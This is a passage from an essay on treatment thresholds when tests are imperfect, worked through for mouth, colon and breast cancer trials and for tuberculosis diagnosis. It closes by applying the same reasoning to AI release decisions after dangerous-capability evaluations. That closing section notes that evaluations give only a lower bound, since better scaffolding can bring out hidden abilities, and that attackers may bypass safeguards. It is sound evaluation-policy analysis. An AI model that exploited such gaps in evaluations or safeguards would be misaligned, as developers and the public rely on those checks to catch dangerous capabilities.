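Nearly all of the benefit must have gone to patients with hidden spread, so the trial also gives a rough value for B. If 45% of patients had hidden spread, the 12.5-point difference in survival means that immediate surgery saved about 28 of every 100 patients with hidden spread. If 30% had it, surgery saved about 42 of every 100. With R still at 0.03, the treatment threshold would be 7% to 10%, well below 20%. However, the confidence intervals imply that the true difference in survival could be anything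 from about 4 to 21 points, and a 4-point difference would raise the threshold to about 26%.

The trial did not test whether 20% is the right dividing line, because most of its patients were well above it. The nearest evidence comes from 71 patients whose tumours were no more than 3 mm deep and who rarely had cancer in their nodes. Of these, 6 of 36 died after immediate surgery and 4 of 35 under observation. That fits with surgery not helping low-risk patients, but the numbers are far too small to establish it.

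Some of the benefit may have come from radiation. *Commentary on Elective versus therapeutic neck dissection in node-negative oral cancer* (2015) reports that 48.6% of the immediate-surgery group had radiation after their first operation, compared with 34% of the observation group. Finding cancer in the removed nodes was a reason to give radiation. This difference makes it harder to tell what surgery achieved by itself, but it matters less to a doctor choosing between the two policies, because the early-surgery policy includes radiation for patients with diseased nodes.

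The trial probably understates R because the researchers did not measure shoulder problems, the main lasting harm of neck dissection. Complications occurred in 6.6% of the immediate-surgery group and 3.6% of the observation group. In studies that de Bree and colleagues review, between 9% and 25% of patients have pain after the limited form of the operation.

### Whether the Mumbai result applies elsewhere

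De Bree and colleagues argue that waiting was unusually dangerous in Mumbai. Fewer than half of the patients whose cancer appeared in the neck survived it, whereas studies elsewhere report success rates of 75% to 100% for late treatment. In 18% of the Mumbai relapses, surgeons could no longer remove the cancer. Dutch hospitals that used ultrasound-guided needles to sample suspicious nodes had fewer late relapses (18% to 28%, compared with 45% in Mumbai), presumably because they found more of the spread at the start.

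The Mumbai surgeons argue the opposite, that waiting could do even more harm in ordinary hospitals because they may watch patients less closely than the trial did. The surgeons examined patients every four weeks for the first six months, and half of the patients also had regular ultrasound scans. The high success rates elsewhere come from studies that did not randomise patients and often selected them carefully. The trial is strong evidence for operating early in hospitals without specialist ultrasound follow-up. The advantage of early surgery could be much smaller where such follow-up is available, but the trial cannot show how much smaller.

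A British trial reported by Hutchison, Ridout and colleagues (2019) in *Nationwide randomised trial evaluating elective neck dissection for early stage oral cancer* also supports early surgery. Dhar, Vaish and D'Cruz (2020), of the Mumbai group, write in their letter *Comment on "Nationwide randomised trial evaluating elective neck dissection"* that the trial stopped before recruiting all its patients because of the Mumbai result.

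*Cervical Lymph Node Metastasis Patterns and Diagnostic Accuracy of Preoperative Staging* reports that, of 148 patients at a hospital in Hannover whose necks had seemed clear, 25 (16.9%) had hidden spread. A surgeon using the 20% threshold would have watched the average patient in this group, while one using a 10% threshold would have operated.

A more sensitive test can avoid this dispute. In a sentinel-node biopsy, surgeons remove only the first nodes that drain the tumour, then clear the rest of the neck if those contain cancer. De Bree and colleagues cite meta-analyses that found a sensitivity of 87% to 92% and a remaining risk of 4% to 6% after a negative result. That risk is below both the 20% threshold and the 7% to 10% that the Mumbai trial suggests. Of 22 patients interviewed after this biopsy, 19 preferred it to an immediate neck dissection, but none had experienced the alternative.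 When de Bree and colleagues wrote in 2019, no randomised trial had compared the two.

### Colon cancer and tumour DNA in the blood

After surgeons remove a colon cancer, cancer cells may remain elsewhere in the body, too few to show on a scan. Chemotherapy can kill them, but most patients with stage II disease, in which the cancer has not reached the lymph nodes, have none left. Cancer cells release fragments of DNA, called circulating tumour DNA (ctDNA), into the blood. Laboratories can identify mutations in the removed tumour and then search for them in the patient's blood. Earlier studies found that more than 80% of patients with detectable ctDNA after surgery relapsed if they had no chemotherapy.

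A blood sample can miss remaining cancer by chance. Suppose a small deposit releases so little DNA that a tube of blood contains, on average, one mutated fragment. About 37% of tubes will contain none, and those will test negative however good the laboratory is. If a second tube were taken on another day, the chance that both would miss the deposit would be about 14%. But if the deposit releases almost no DNA into the blood, both samples will probably be negative.

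Tie, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *Circulating Tumor DNA Analysis Guiding Adjuvant Therapy in Stage II Colon Cancer*, used the test to decide who should have chemotherapy. Their trial, DYNAMIC, had 455 Australian patients in two groups. Doctors treated one group in the usual way, according to the features of the tumour. The other group gave blood samples four and seven weeks after surgery, and received chemotherapy if either sample was positive and none if both were negative.

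The blood test still missed many patients who relapsed. *Report from the 24th Annual Western Canadian Gastrointestinal Cancer Consensus Conference* breaks down 23 relapses in the group that had the blood test. The test had been negative in all eight patients whose cancer returned only near the original site, and in seven of the 15 whose cancer returned in distant organs.

The test detected only 8 of the 23 relapses (35%). This figure understates its sensitivity, because patients with positive results had chemotherapy, which probably prevented some relapses. If 80% of the 45 patients with positive results would have relapsed without chemotherapy, the test detected 36 of 51 potential relapses, a sensitivity of about 71%. Its specificity would be about 96%. Chemotherapy did not affect the measured risk after a negative result, because those patients went untreated. Of these 246 patients, 15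 (6%) relapsed or died during a median follow-up of about three years.

DYNAMIC-III tested a similar policy in stage III colon cancer, which has spread to the lymph nodes. Patients with negative blood tests had either standard chemotherapy or less treatment. Tie, Wang and colleagues (2025) published the results in *Circulating tumor DNA-guided adjuvant therapy in locally advanced colon cancer*, but the results below come from ESMO Daily Reporter's *ctDNA guided adjuvant chemotherapy in colon cancer not ready for prime time*.

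| | DYNAMIC, stage II | DYNAMIC-III, stage III |
|---|---|---|
| Patients compared | 441, with either test result | 702, all with negative tests |
| Alive without recurrence, blood-test policy | 93.5% at two years | 85.3% at three years |
| Alive without recurrence, standard care | 92.4% at two years | 88.1% at three years |
| Difference (95% confidence interval) | +1.1 points (−4.1 to +6.2) | −2.8 points (−8.0 to +2.3) |
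| Non-inferiority margin | −8.5 points | −7.5 points |

In DYNAMIC, the policy reduced the share of patients who had chemotherapy from 28% to 15%. *Circulating tumor DNA analysis guiding adjuvant therapy in stage II colon cancer* (2025) reports that results were still similar after five years, when 88% of the blood-test group and 87% of the standard group were alive without recurrence, a difference of 1.1 points (−5.8 to 8.0).

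### What a non-inferiority margin permits one to conclude

Both colon trials were non-inferiority trials, which researchers use to test whether patients do much worse with less treatment. They first choose a margin, the largest loss they will accept. If every value in the confidence interval is better than that loss, they call the new policy non-inferior.

DYNAMIC met this standard because the worst result in its interval, a loss of 4.1 points, was smaller than the margin of 8.5. The blood-test policy was therefore probably not as much as 8.5 points worse than standard care, but the trial does not show that the two policies are equally good. A patient who would accept a loss of at most 2 points to avoid chemotherapy cannot tell from DYNAMIC whether the loss is that small.

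The margin of 8.5 percentage points was also generous. Tie and colleagues chose it to exclude the largest benefit that oxaliplatin, a stronger type of chemotherapy, might bring in stage II disease. They expected about 16% of patients in the standard group to relapse or die within two years, but only 7.6% did, so an increase of 8.5 points would have more than doubled the rate.

Only 28% of patients in the standard group received chemotherapy, which makes the comparison less informative about withholding it. Suppose chemotherapy raised recurrence-free survival by ten points among those patients. Giving it to no one would then have lowered the group's average by just 2.8 points, so that policy could also have passed as non-inferior. The low relapse rate among the untreated patients is better evidence for withholding chemotherapy after a negative test.

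*Circulating tumor DNA in gastrointestinal cancers* also criticises the wide margin, and notes that the policy raised oxaliplatin use from 2.7% of patients to 9.5%. If the stronger drug prevented relapses in patients with positive tests, it could have offset some harm to untreated patients with negative tests. The trial compared two whole policies, so it cannot separate these effects.

DYNAMIC-III did not show that less treatment was non-inferior, because the confidence interval extended to a loss of 8.0 percentage points, just beyond the margin of 7.5. It did not show harm either, since the interval also includes no difference and a small benefit. The best single estimate is a loss of 2.8 points, or about one extra relapse or death for every 36 patients who had less treatment.

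### The same blood test at a low and a high prior risk

After a negative blood test, stage III patients still have a higher risk of relapse than stage II patients because their risk was higher before the test. Surgery alone can cure more than 80% of stage II patients, according to Tie and colleagues, but only about half of stage III patients. Suppose the risk of relapse before testing is 20% in stage II and 45% in stage III, and the test has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 96% in both groups, close to the estimates from DYNAMIC.

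| | Stage II | Stage III |
|---|---|---|
| Prior risk of relapse | 20% | 45% |
| Remaining risk after a negative test | 7% | 20% |
| Reduction in risk if chemotherapy prevents 30% of relapses | 2 points | 6 points |

A patient might reasonably accept chemotherapy only if it lowered her risk of relapse by at least 4 percentage points, because oxaliplatin can cause lifelong nerve damage. Her treatment threshold would then be 4/0.30, or about 13%. After a negative test, she should decline chemotherapy if she had stage II disease and accept it if she had stage III, although the test is equally accurate in both stages.

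Stage is only a rough guide to the prior. Among patients with negative tests in DYNAMIC, outcomes varied with how far the tumour had grown and how aggressive it looked. Three years after surgery, 96.7% of those with low-risk tumours were alive without recurrence, compared with 85.1% of those with high-risk tumours. The figure was 81.3% for patients with T4 tumours, which had grown furthest through the bowel wall. A stage II patient with a T4 tumour and a negative test may therefore have about as much remaining risk as the stage III patient in the table. These comparisons were exploratory and the groups were small, but the results are consistent with Bayes' rule. Tie and colleagues concluded only that low-risk patients with negative tests should not have chemotherapy.

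DYNAMIC-III also had a lower-risk group, whose tumours had grown less deeply and who had few diseased nodes. OncoDaily's *DYNAMIC-III Trial at ESMO 2025 Presidential* reports that 91.0% of the patients in this group who had less treatment were alive without recurrence after three years, compared with 93.2% of those who had standard treatment. The confidence interval extended to a loss of 7.2 points, just inside the margin of 7.5. This is weak evidence that less treatment is safe for these patients in particular, because their estimated loss of 2.2 points was almost the same as the 2.8 points in the whole trial.

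### Breast cancer and the armpit nodes

Breast cancer often spreads first to lymph nodes in the armpit. Surgeons used to remove most of these nodes, which left many women with lymphoedema, a lasting swelling of the arm. Sentinel-node biopsy reduced this harm by letting women with clear sentinel nodes keep the rest. The biopsy misses fewer than 10% of women with diseased nodes, according to *BJS commission on the surgical management of the axilla in breast cancer*, and these misses seem to have had little effect on patients.

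The American trial ACOSOG Z0011 went further and left nodes in place after a positive biopsy. It included 891 women with cancer in one or two sentinel nodes, who either had the remaining armpit nodes removed or had no further armpit surgery. Of the women who had the remaining nodes removed, 27% had cancer in them. About the same share of the other group must have been left with diseased nodes.

Women who kept their lymph nodes had no worse survival than those who had them removed. *What is the future of axillary surgery for breast cancer?* reports that 92.5% of the women who kept their nodes were alive after five years, compared with 91.8% of the others, with an adjusted hazard ratio for death of 0.87. After ten years, cancer had returned in the nodes of only 1.5% of the women who kept them and 0.5% of the others, according to *Current controversies in radiotherapy for breast cancer*. *The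 Role of Adjuvant Radiotherapy in the Treatment of Breast Cancer* reports that, after one year, lymphoedema affected 2% of the women who kept their nodes and 13% of those who had them removed, with similar results for infection and numbness.

The researchers planned to enroll 1,900 women but stopped early because recruitment was slow and few women were dying. *Validating the ACOSOG Z0011 Trial Result* reports 94 deaths in the first analysis. With 94 deaths, a hazard ratio of 0.87 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.6 to 1.3, so the trial could not rule out that leaving the nodes moderately increased deaths. The ten-year results also showed non-inferiority, but they included only 16 more deaths.

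Two later trials tested whether women with small tumours need the sentinel-node biopsy. SOUND randomised 1,463 women in Italy, Spain, Switzerland and Chile who had tumours of up to 2 cm and a normal ultrasound of the armpit. *Toward the Abandonment of Axillary Surgery* reports that after five years, 98.0% of the women without armpit surgery were alive and free of distant spread, compared with 97.7% of those who had the biopsy. INSEMA, in Germany and Austria, also included women with larger tumours. After a median of six years, survival free of invasive cancer was non-inferior in women who did not have the biopsy.

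Longer follow-up could change these results. The SOUND researchers acknowledge in *Sentinel Lymph Node Biopsy vs No Axillary Surgery* that their patients had a low risk of early recurrence and that most had a type of breast cancer that tends to return late. They plan another analysis after ten years.

### Treatment that patients received anyway

Women in the breast cancer trials received other treatments that could have destroyed missed cancer in the lymph nodes that surgeons left behind. In Z0011, women had radiation to the whole breast, and 96% had drug treatment such as chemotherapy or hormone therapy. Doctors were not supposed to aim radiation at the lymph nodes, but about half of the women had a radiation field that reached higher towards the armpit than the standard one, and 19% had radiation to nodes above the collarbone.

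Z0011 therefore shows that removing more nodes adds little for women who also have radiation and drugs. It doesn't show that cancer in the nodes is harmless, and a woman who declined those treatments could not rely on the result. The Dutch rectal cancer study had the same limitation, since nearly all its patients had radiation before surgery. Women in SOUND and INSEMA also had radiation after breast surgery, as *Omission of Sentinel Lymph Node Biopsy in Early-Stage Breast Cancer* describes.

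Other treatment can also make a test unnecessary. Doctors once relied on sentinel-node biopsy to decide whether to remove a woman's remaining nodes and which drugs to give her. After Z0011, surgeons often left the remaining nodes in place when one or two were diseased, and the *BJS commission* notes that doctors now choose drugs mainly by the biology of the tumour. If neither a positive nor a negative result would change the treatment, the biopsy can only do harm. But it remains useful for some women, because a positive node still affects their choice of drugs or radiation.

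### How much treating now improves on treating later

Remaining risk alone does not easily explain the trial results. The table compares the chance of hidden disease in each trial with what patients gained from the fuller treatment. The colon cancer risks are the estimates above, and the outcomes differ between trials.

| Trial | Chance of hidden disease | Gain from fuller or earlier treatment |
|---|---|---|
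| Mouth cancer, Mumbai | 30% to 45% | 12.5 points in three-year survival |
| Breast cancer, Z0011 | 27% | −0.7 points in five-year survival |
| Colon cancer, DYNAMIC-III | About 20% | 2.8 points in three-year recurrence-free survival |

Women in Z0011 had a higher chance of remaining disease than the patients in DYNAMIC-III, yet treating it had no visible benefit. The chance was nearly as high as the lower estimate for Mumbai, where waiting cost many lives. The main difference lies in B, which for these decisions is the advantage of treating missed disease now instead of later:

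B = chance that the disease progresses if left × (success of treating now − success of treating later)

In mouth cancer, both parts were large. Cancer appeared in 45% of the untreated necks, so most of the hidden spread must have progressed. Of the 114 patients in whom it appeared, 60 died of the disease, so late treatment saved roughly 47%. If immediate treatment would have saved 75%, B is 0.28, the lower of the two values from the trial.

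In breast cancer, remaining disease rarely progressed. About 27% of the women in Z0011 had disease in the nodes that surgeons left, but only 1.5% had a recurrence there within ten years, or about one in 18 of those with remaining disease. Even if immediate surgery always succeeded and late surgery always failed, preventing these recurrences would give a B of only about 0.06. The actual trade-off was even less favourable. Removing the nodes prevented about one nodal recurrence per 100 women and caused about 11 more cases of lymphoedema. Surgery would be worthwhile only for a woman who considered a nodal recurrence at least 11 times as bad as lymphoedema, unless leaving the nodes also allowed cancer to spread elsewhere. The survival results show no sign of such spread.

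Colon cancer is harder to classify because a negative blood test does not show which patients have disease that it missed. The best direct evidence about treating early comes from patients with positive tests. In the CIRCULATE trial (CancerNetwork, 2026), 19% of the 21 stage II patients who had chemotherapy after a positive test relapsed within three years, compared with 62% of the 15 who were only observed (hazard ratio 0.23, 0.06 to 0.87). That is a large benefit, but it comes from 36 patients who followed the trial plan, and disease that releases less DNA might respond differently. Observational studies cited in *Minimal residual disease testing in gastrointestinal cancers* found no apparent benefit from chemotherapy in patients with negative tests. However, doctors chose who received it, so a real benefit could be hidden if they gave it to patients at higher risk.

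DYNAMIC-III also included 259 stage III patients with positive tests, and doctors gave half of them stronger or longer chemotherapy than planned. *Highlights of ASCO 2025* reports a median time to recurrence or death of 29.2 months with the stronger treatment and 36.8 months without it (hazard ratio 1.11, 90% confidence interval 0.83 to 1.48). These patients were at much higher risk than those with negative tests, but B for the extra chemotherapy was apparently close to zero.

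B depends on how well late treatment works, so doctors can change the treatment threshold without changing the test. In the simplified model of mouth cancer, increasing the success rate of late treatment from 50% to 55% raised the threshold from 21% to 32%. A patient with a 25% risk of hidden spread could then reasonably wait at a hospital that finds and treats relapses early, but should have immediate surgery at one that does not.

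## Tuberculosis treatment without a positive test

Doctors in countries where tuberculosis is common often treat patients for it without a positive test, a practice known as empirical treatment. The usual test is sputum microscopy, in which a technician looks for the bacteria in coughed-up phlegm. It misses many cases, especially in patients with HIV. Growing the bacteria in a laboratory culture finds more cases, but according to *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, the results often arrive after the doctor has had to decide whether to treat.

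Tuberculosis killed 1.6 million people in 2017. Standard treatment lasts six months, with four antibiotics for the first two months and two of those drugs for the remaining four. The drugs are widely available but can damage the liver. Since missing a case can be fatal and needless treatment is usually tolerable, the treatment threshold should be low.

### The Xpert test

In 2010 the World Health Organization endorsed Xpert MTB/RIF, an automated test that detects DNA from tuberculosis bacteria in sputum within about two hours. A systematic review cited in *Cost-effectiveness of Xpert MTB/RIF for tuberculosis diagnosis in South Africa* found that, judged against culture, the test had a sensitivity of 88% (80% in people with HIV) and a specificity of 98%. *Treatment decisions and mortality in HIV-positive presumptive smear-negative TB* gives sensitivities of 70% for Xpert and 35% for microscopy.

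Two large trials found no clear benefit from Xpert, even though finding so many more cases should save lives. TB-NEAT (Theron and colleagues, 2014) randomly assigned 1,502 patients with symptoms at clinics in South Africa, Tanzania, Zambia and Zimbabwe to Xpert or microscopy. Tuberculosis patients in the two groups were about equally ill after two months and after six. About 8% of all the patients in the trial died.

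XTEND (Churchyard and colleagues, 2015) randomised 20 South African laboratories, serving 4,656 study patients, to use either Xpert or microscopy. Within six months, 91 of 2,324 patients in the Xpert group had died (3.9%), compared with 116 of 2,332 in the microscopy group (5.0%). After adjustment for differences between the groups, the risk of death was 1.10 times as high with Xpert as with microscopy (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 1.62).

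*Effect of Xpert MTB/RIF on clinical outcomes in routine care settings* (Di Tanna, Khaki and colleagues, 2019) combined patient records from these trials and three others. In the three trials that measured deaths at six months, 4.5% of patients died with Xpert and 5.3% with microscopy, an odds ratio of 0.88 (0.68 to 1.14). The data are compatible with a substantial reduction in deaths, no effect or a small increase. In a secondary analysis of people with HIV, the death rate was 24% lower with Xpert (hazard ratio 0.76, 0.60 to 0.97). Di Tanna and colleagues call this modest evidence that needs replication.

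### When to treat whatever the result

Cassidy and Manski offer an explanation based on how doctors decide whether to treat. In their model, a doctor sees a patient's symptoms and history, then either treats immediately or orders a test and waits for the result before deciding.

Treating without a test is the best choice when the probability of tuberculosis before testing is above the test-treatment threshold. If the test is harmless, a patient is above this threshold when the probability of tuberculosis after a negative result would still be high enough to justify treatment.

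Suppose 1,000 people with HIV have symptoms, and leaving a case untreated is 19 times as bad as treating someone needlessly. The treatment threshold is then 5% (B is 19 and R is 1). Both tests are harmless and have 98% specificity, but microscopy has 35% sensitivity and Xpert has 70%.

| | Microscopy | Xpert |
|---|---|---|
| 200 have tuberculosis: cases missed | 130 | 60 |
| Remaining risk after a negative result | 14.2% | 7.1% |
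| 100 have tuberculosis: cases missed | 65 | 30 |
| Remaining risk after a negative result | 6.9% | 3.3% |

If 200 of the 1,000 people have tuberculosis, the doctor should treat everyone whichever test she uses. Xpert finds 70 more cases, but those patients would have received the drugs anyway, so finding them saves no lives.

If only 100 have it, replacing microscopy with Xpert does change the decision. Everyone with a negative microscopy result should receive treatment, but people with a negative Xpert result should not. Xpert spares 882 healthy people six months of drugs and leaves 30 people with tuberculosis untreated, for a net gain of 882 − 30 × 19 = 312 units. Deaths would probably rise slightly because those 30 people go untreated, so a trial that counted only deaths could make a beneficial test look ineffective or even harmful.

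The model leaves out the spread of infection. An untreated patient can infect others, and including this would raise B and strengthen the case for treating without a positive test. Needless treatment can also do harm beyond its side effects, because a doctor who assumes that a patient has tuberculosis may stop looking for the real cause of the illness.

### Whether empirical treatment explains the trial results

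In the Center for Global Development's *Managing “Deep” Uncertainty in Global Health*, Cassidy and Manski claim only that treating without testing "may partly explain" the disappointing results. Theron (2014) had raised the same possibility in *Do high rates of empirical treatment undermine the potential effect*. If this explanation is right, Xpert should have had little effect on how many patients received treatment.

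In TB-NEAT, doctors treated 315 of the 744 patients in the Xpert group (42%) and 332 of the 758 in the microscopy group (44%). They must have treated many patients even though microscopy had missed their tuberculosis.

The explanation fits XTEND less well. Only 541 of its 4,656 patients (12%) received tuberculosis treatment, so most people with negative tests went untreated. Xpert therefore had more potential to save lives in XTEND, if many of the untreated patients had tuberculosis.

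Another explanation is that the trials were too small. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 outpatients have tuberculosis, Xpert finds 30 more of them than microscopy, and treatment saves one in ten of those 30 within six months. Xpert would prevent three deaths. If about 50 of the 1,000 would have died without it, mostly of other causes, Xpert would reduce deaths by only 6%, or by 3% if doctors would have treated half of the 30 anyway. Di Tanna and colleagues calculate that detecting even a 12% reduction, from 8% to 7%, would take about 16,000 patients in each group. Their main analysis of deaths included only 8,142 patients across both groups.

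Xpert may also have worked less well in ordinary clinics than in early studies. Another article from the Center for Global Development notes that the machine needs constant electricity and air conditioning. *Uncertainty in tuberculosis clinical decision-making* reports that many outlying clinics do not have the machine. Even in the trials, the median wait for treatment was four days with Xpert and five with microscopy. Xpert also cannot help patients who never reach a clinic or who leave before treatment begins.

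Individual trials probably found no clear effect of Xpert on deaths both because they were small and because clinicians treated patients without a positive test. The pooled results do not rule out an effect, so there may be less to explain than the individual trials suggested.

### How doctors act on a negative result

Doctors' decisions partly follow the threshold model. *Factors associated with tuberculosis treatment initiation among bacteriologically negative individuals*, a 2025 analysis of patient records from several studies, found that doctors were substantially less likely to treat after a negative Xpert result than after negative microscopy. They were more likely to treat men, people with a cough or previous tuberculosis, and people with untreated HIV. They were also much more likely to treat people with an abnormal chest X-ray.

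Treatment without a positive test remains common in hospitals, where patients are sicker. *Early Empirical Tuberculosis Treatment in HIV-Positive Patients Admitted to Hospital* describes a trial of tuberculosis screening in South African patients with HIV. Doctors started 240 of these patients on tuberculosis treatment in hospital, and only 123 of the 240 had a positive test.

Doctors may still choose the wrong patients. *Clinical and Radiographic Factors Do Not Accurately Diagnose Smear-Negative Tuberculosis* reports on 177 Ugandan patients with HIV who had negative microscopy and survived to leave hospital. Doctors treated 45 of them, and cultures later showed tuberculosis in 23 of these patients (51%). Cultures showed it in 40 of the 132 untreated patients (30%). Doctors had therefore treated only 23 of the 63 patients with tuberculosis, a sensitivity of 37%.

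Leaving those 132 patients untreated was justified only if missing tuberculosis was less than 2.3 times (92/40) as bad as treating someone needlessly. That seems too low for a disease that often kills people with HIV, so a doctor who could not tell these patients apart should have treated them all. Empirical treatment does not make a better test redundant, since doctors using their judgement in this study had missed most of the cases that microscopy missed.

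Where Xpert is routine, doctors have fewer missed cases to catch by clinical judgement. In *Empiric treatment of pulmonary TB in the Xpert era*, Xpert had a sensitivity of 92%. Adding doctors' own diagnoses raised sensitivity to 95% but substantially reduced specificity.

*Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* (Decroo, Henríquez-Trujillo and colleagues, 2017) shows that a negative Xpert result can still leave a meaningful risk of tuberculosis. The paper discusses 90 Ugandan patients with HIV and negative microscopy who started treatment. Xpert was positive in 18 and negative in 22, and the other 50 never had the test. Decroo and colleagues put the probability of tuberculosis before testing at 17%, and Xpert's sensitivity in such patients at 61%, with a specificity of 99%. The risk after a negative result was therefore about 7.5%. Treating the 22 patients who tested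 negative was reasonable if missing tuberculosis was more than about 12 times as bad as treating someone needlessly.

Comparing treated and untreated patients does not show whether treating without a positive test was the right decision. *Mortality in the first six months among HIV-positive and HIV-negative patients* found that doctors tended to treat the sickest people, who were more likely to die anyway. Among patients without HIV, those treated empirically had a higher risk of death than those who were not, which may reflect how ill they were rather than harm from the drugs.

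Experts disagree about which diagnostic error deserves more attention. In *Nature Medicine*, van Lieshout Titan, Dodd and colleagues (2026) estimated the number of incorrect tuberculosis diagnoses in low- and middle-income countries and called for better tests. Lucica Ditiu, who heads the Stop TB Partnership, told Michigan Public (2026) that it would be "very damaging" if the study discouraged doctors from diagnosing tuberculosis by symptoms. She considers the many undiagnosed cases the bigger problem. Both concerns can be valid, because a clinic may treat many people needlessly while others nearby go undiagnosed.

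### Treating everyone with advanced HIV

Two randomised trials tested whether doctors should give tuberculosis treatment to everyone in a high-risk group. The patients had advanced HIV, with very low counts of CD4 cells (the immune cells that HIV destroys), and were about to start HIV drugs. Many such patients die soon after starting these drugs, often from tuberculosis that tests have missed.

REMEMBER enrolled 850 people with fewer than 50 CD4 cells per cubic millimetre of blood, at 18 clinics in ten countries. *Integrative Multi-Omics Reveals Serum Markers of Tuberculosis in Advanced HIV* describes the design. Researchers checked symptoms, sputum and chest X-rays, and excluded anyone with confirmed or suspected tuberculosis. Only five clinics used Xpert. Half of the patients received the full four-drug treatment, and the others received isoniazid, one of the four drugs, which doctors also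 use alone to prevent tuberculosis.

The full four-drug treatment did not reduce deaths compared with isoniazid. Hosseinipour and colleagues reported in 2016 that, after 24 weeks, 22 people in each group (about 5%) had died or could not be traced. Severe symptoms occurred in 12% of those on four drugs and 11% of those on isoniazid, and severe laboratory abnormalities in 23% of each group.

The STATIS trial, reported by Blanc, Anglaret and Laureillard (2020), included 1,047 adults with HIV in Ivory Coast, Uganda, Cambodia and Vietnam who had fewer than 100 CD4 cells per cubic millimetre of blood. One group received tuberculosis treatment immediately. The other had a urine test, a chest X-ray and the Xpert test, and received treatment only if the results suggested tuberculosis. Doctors asked untreated patients about symptoms at every visit and repeated the tests for those who had any.

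| | Test-guided treatment | Treatment for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 525 | 522 |
| Started tuberculosis treatment | 93 | 521 |
| Died within 24 weeks | 36 | 33 |
| Died within 48 weeks | 45 | 45 |
| Of these, from tuberculosis | 17 | 4 |
| Of these, from unknown causes | 6 | 15 |
| Severe drug-related adverse event within 48 weeks | 39 | 94 |

Treating everyone led to severe drug-related events in about one extra patient in ten, with no fewer deaths after 48 weeks. The hazard ratio for death was 1.01, with a confidence interval of 0.67 to 1.52, so the results are compatible with anything from a reduction of a third to an increase of half.

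### Why treating everyone did not save more lives

The first round of tests in STATIS missed many cases. It found tuberculosis in 49 people in the test-guided group, and doctors diagnosed another 44 by week 24. If all 44 already had the disease at the start, the tests' sensitivity was only 53%, and the remaining risk after a negative result was 44/476, or 9%. Some of the 44 may have developed tuberculosis later, in which case the sensitivity was higher and the remaining risk lower.

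Follow-up limited the harm from those misses, because doctors diagnosed 38 of the 44 within eight weeks and could then treat them. B was therefore only the advantage of starting treatment a few weeks earlier. On these figures, treating all 476 people with negative tests would be worthwhile only if that delay was about ten times as bad as needless treatment (432/44).

The comparison group in REMEMBER received isoniazid as preventive treatment. *Programmatic effectiveness of tuberculosis preventive treatment for people with HIV* notes that preventive treatment reduced both tuberculosis and deaths in randomised trials. The three extra drugs could therefore help only as much as they improved on isoniazid. Screening had also removed the people most likely to have tuberculosis, which lowered the risk among those who remained.

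Tuberculosis treatment could not prevent most of the deaths either. In the test-guided group in STATIS, doctors attributed 17 of the 45 deaths to tuberculosis. Even if treating everyone had prevented all 17 and done no harm, deaths would have fallen by only 38%. Other patients died of bacterial infections or other illnesses linked to AIDS. The researchers had hoped the tuberculosis drug rifampicin would also prevent some bacterial infections, but found no sign that it did.

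Tuberculosis deaths fell from 17 to 4, but deaths from unknown causes rose from 6 to 15. The committees that classified the deaths knew which treatment each patient had received, and may have been less likely to attribute a death to tuberculosis when the patient was already taking drugs for it. Treatment may also have prevented some tuberculosis deaths and contributed to other deaths, through side effects or because the group treated as a precaution started HIV drugs about two weeks later. The trial's data are not enough to tell these possibilities apart, so total deaths are the safer comparison.

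The count of tuberculosis cases is even less reliable. By week 24, doctors had diagnosed tuberculosis in 17.9% of the test-guided group and 3.0% of the group in which everyone received treatment. But the second group had no sputum or urine test at the start, so most of its hidden cases went uncounted.

STATIS does not show that a clinic with only microscopy should withhold treatment after a negative result. Blanc and colleagues acknowledge that neither of the policies they compared matched ordinary care at the time, when most doctors relied on microscopy. If patients with negative results may not return, a missed case is more likely to be fatal, so B is larger and the treatment threshold is lower.

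Another trial, TB Fast Track, was closer to ordinary care. *Evaluation of a point-of-care tuberculosis test-and-treat algorithm on early mortality* describes how nurses at South African clinics used a set of rules to identify the people with advanced HIV at highest risk and quickly start them on tuberculosis treatment. According to Blanc and colleagues, the trial found no reduction in deaths or hospital admissions after six months. Good follow-up is therefore unlikely to be the whole reason broader treatment failed to save more lives.

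## What a clean AI safety evaluation can establish

In the medical studies, researchers could eventually find out who had the disease, or at least count the deaths. A developer deciding whether to release an AI model after a clean evaluation faces the same kind of choice with much less data.

### A release decision in medical terms

The hazard is a dangerous capability, such as the ability to help an amateur make a biological weapon. The test is a dangerous capability evaluation, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes as a check for prespecified capabilities that informs later decisions. The treatment could be a filter that blocks dangerous requests, access for vetted users only, or a delay. These treatments differ in burden, as closer follow-up, radiation and hormone drugs do for the prostate patient, so each has its own treatment threshold.

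B is the harm that a safeguard would prevent if the model were hazardous, and is smaller if attackers can bypass the safeguard. R is the loss from applying the safeguard to a model that doesn't need it, including refused legitimate requests and lost revenue. A patient bears both kinds of loss, but with AI, the developer bears much of the loss from a delay, while outsiders would suffer most of the harm from a missed hazard. A loss ratio that suits the developer may therefore be too low for everyone else.

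Here is an invented example. A developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has a dangerous capability, and its evaluation has a specificity of 90%. If omitting a safeguard from a hazardous model is 100 times as bad as adding one needlessly, the required sensitivity is:

1 − 0.90 × (1/100) × (0.90/0.10) = 91.9%

The evaluation must detect about 92% of hazardous models before a pass justifies omitting the safeguard. At a loss ratio of 20, it must detect only about 60%.

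Suppose the evaluation detects 80% of hazardous models. Of 1,000 models like the one tested, 100 would be hazardous, and 20 of those would pass, along with 810 of the other 900. A model that passes therefore has a 20/830, or 2.4%, chance of being hazardous. The treatment threshold is 1.0% at a loss ratio of 100 and 4.8% at a ratio of 20, so the developer should add the safeguard if the ratio is 100 and can omit it if the ratio is 20.

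### Why success is stronger evidence than failure

Completing a task shows that a model can do it, but failing may mean only that the evaluators did not find the right way to bring out the ability. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, therefore argue that evaluations establish a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper bound. Their example is GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited only 5% of the software flaws of one type in a cybersecurity test. When other researchers gave the same model better scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps), it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them with several attempts.

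OpenAI's safety framework describes any one-time attempt to draw out a model's abilities as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" (quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability.

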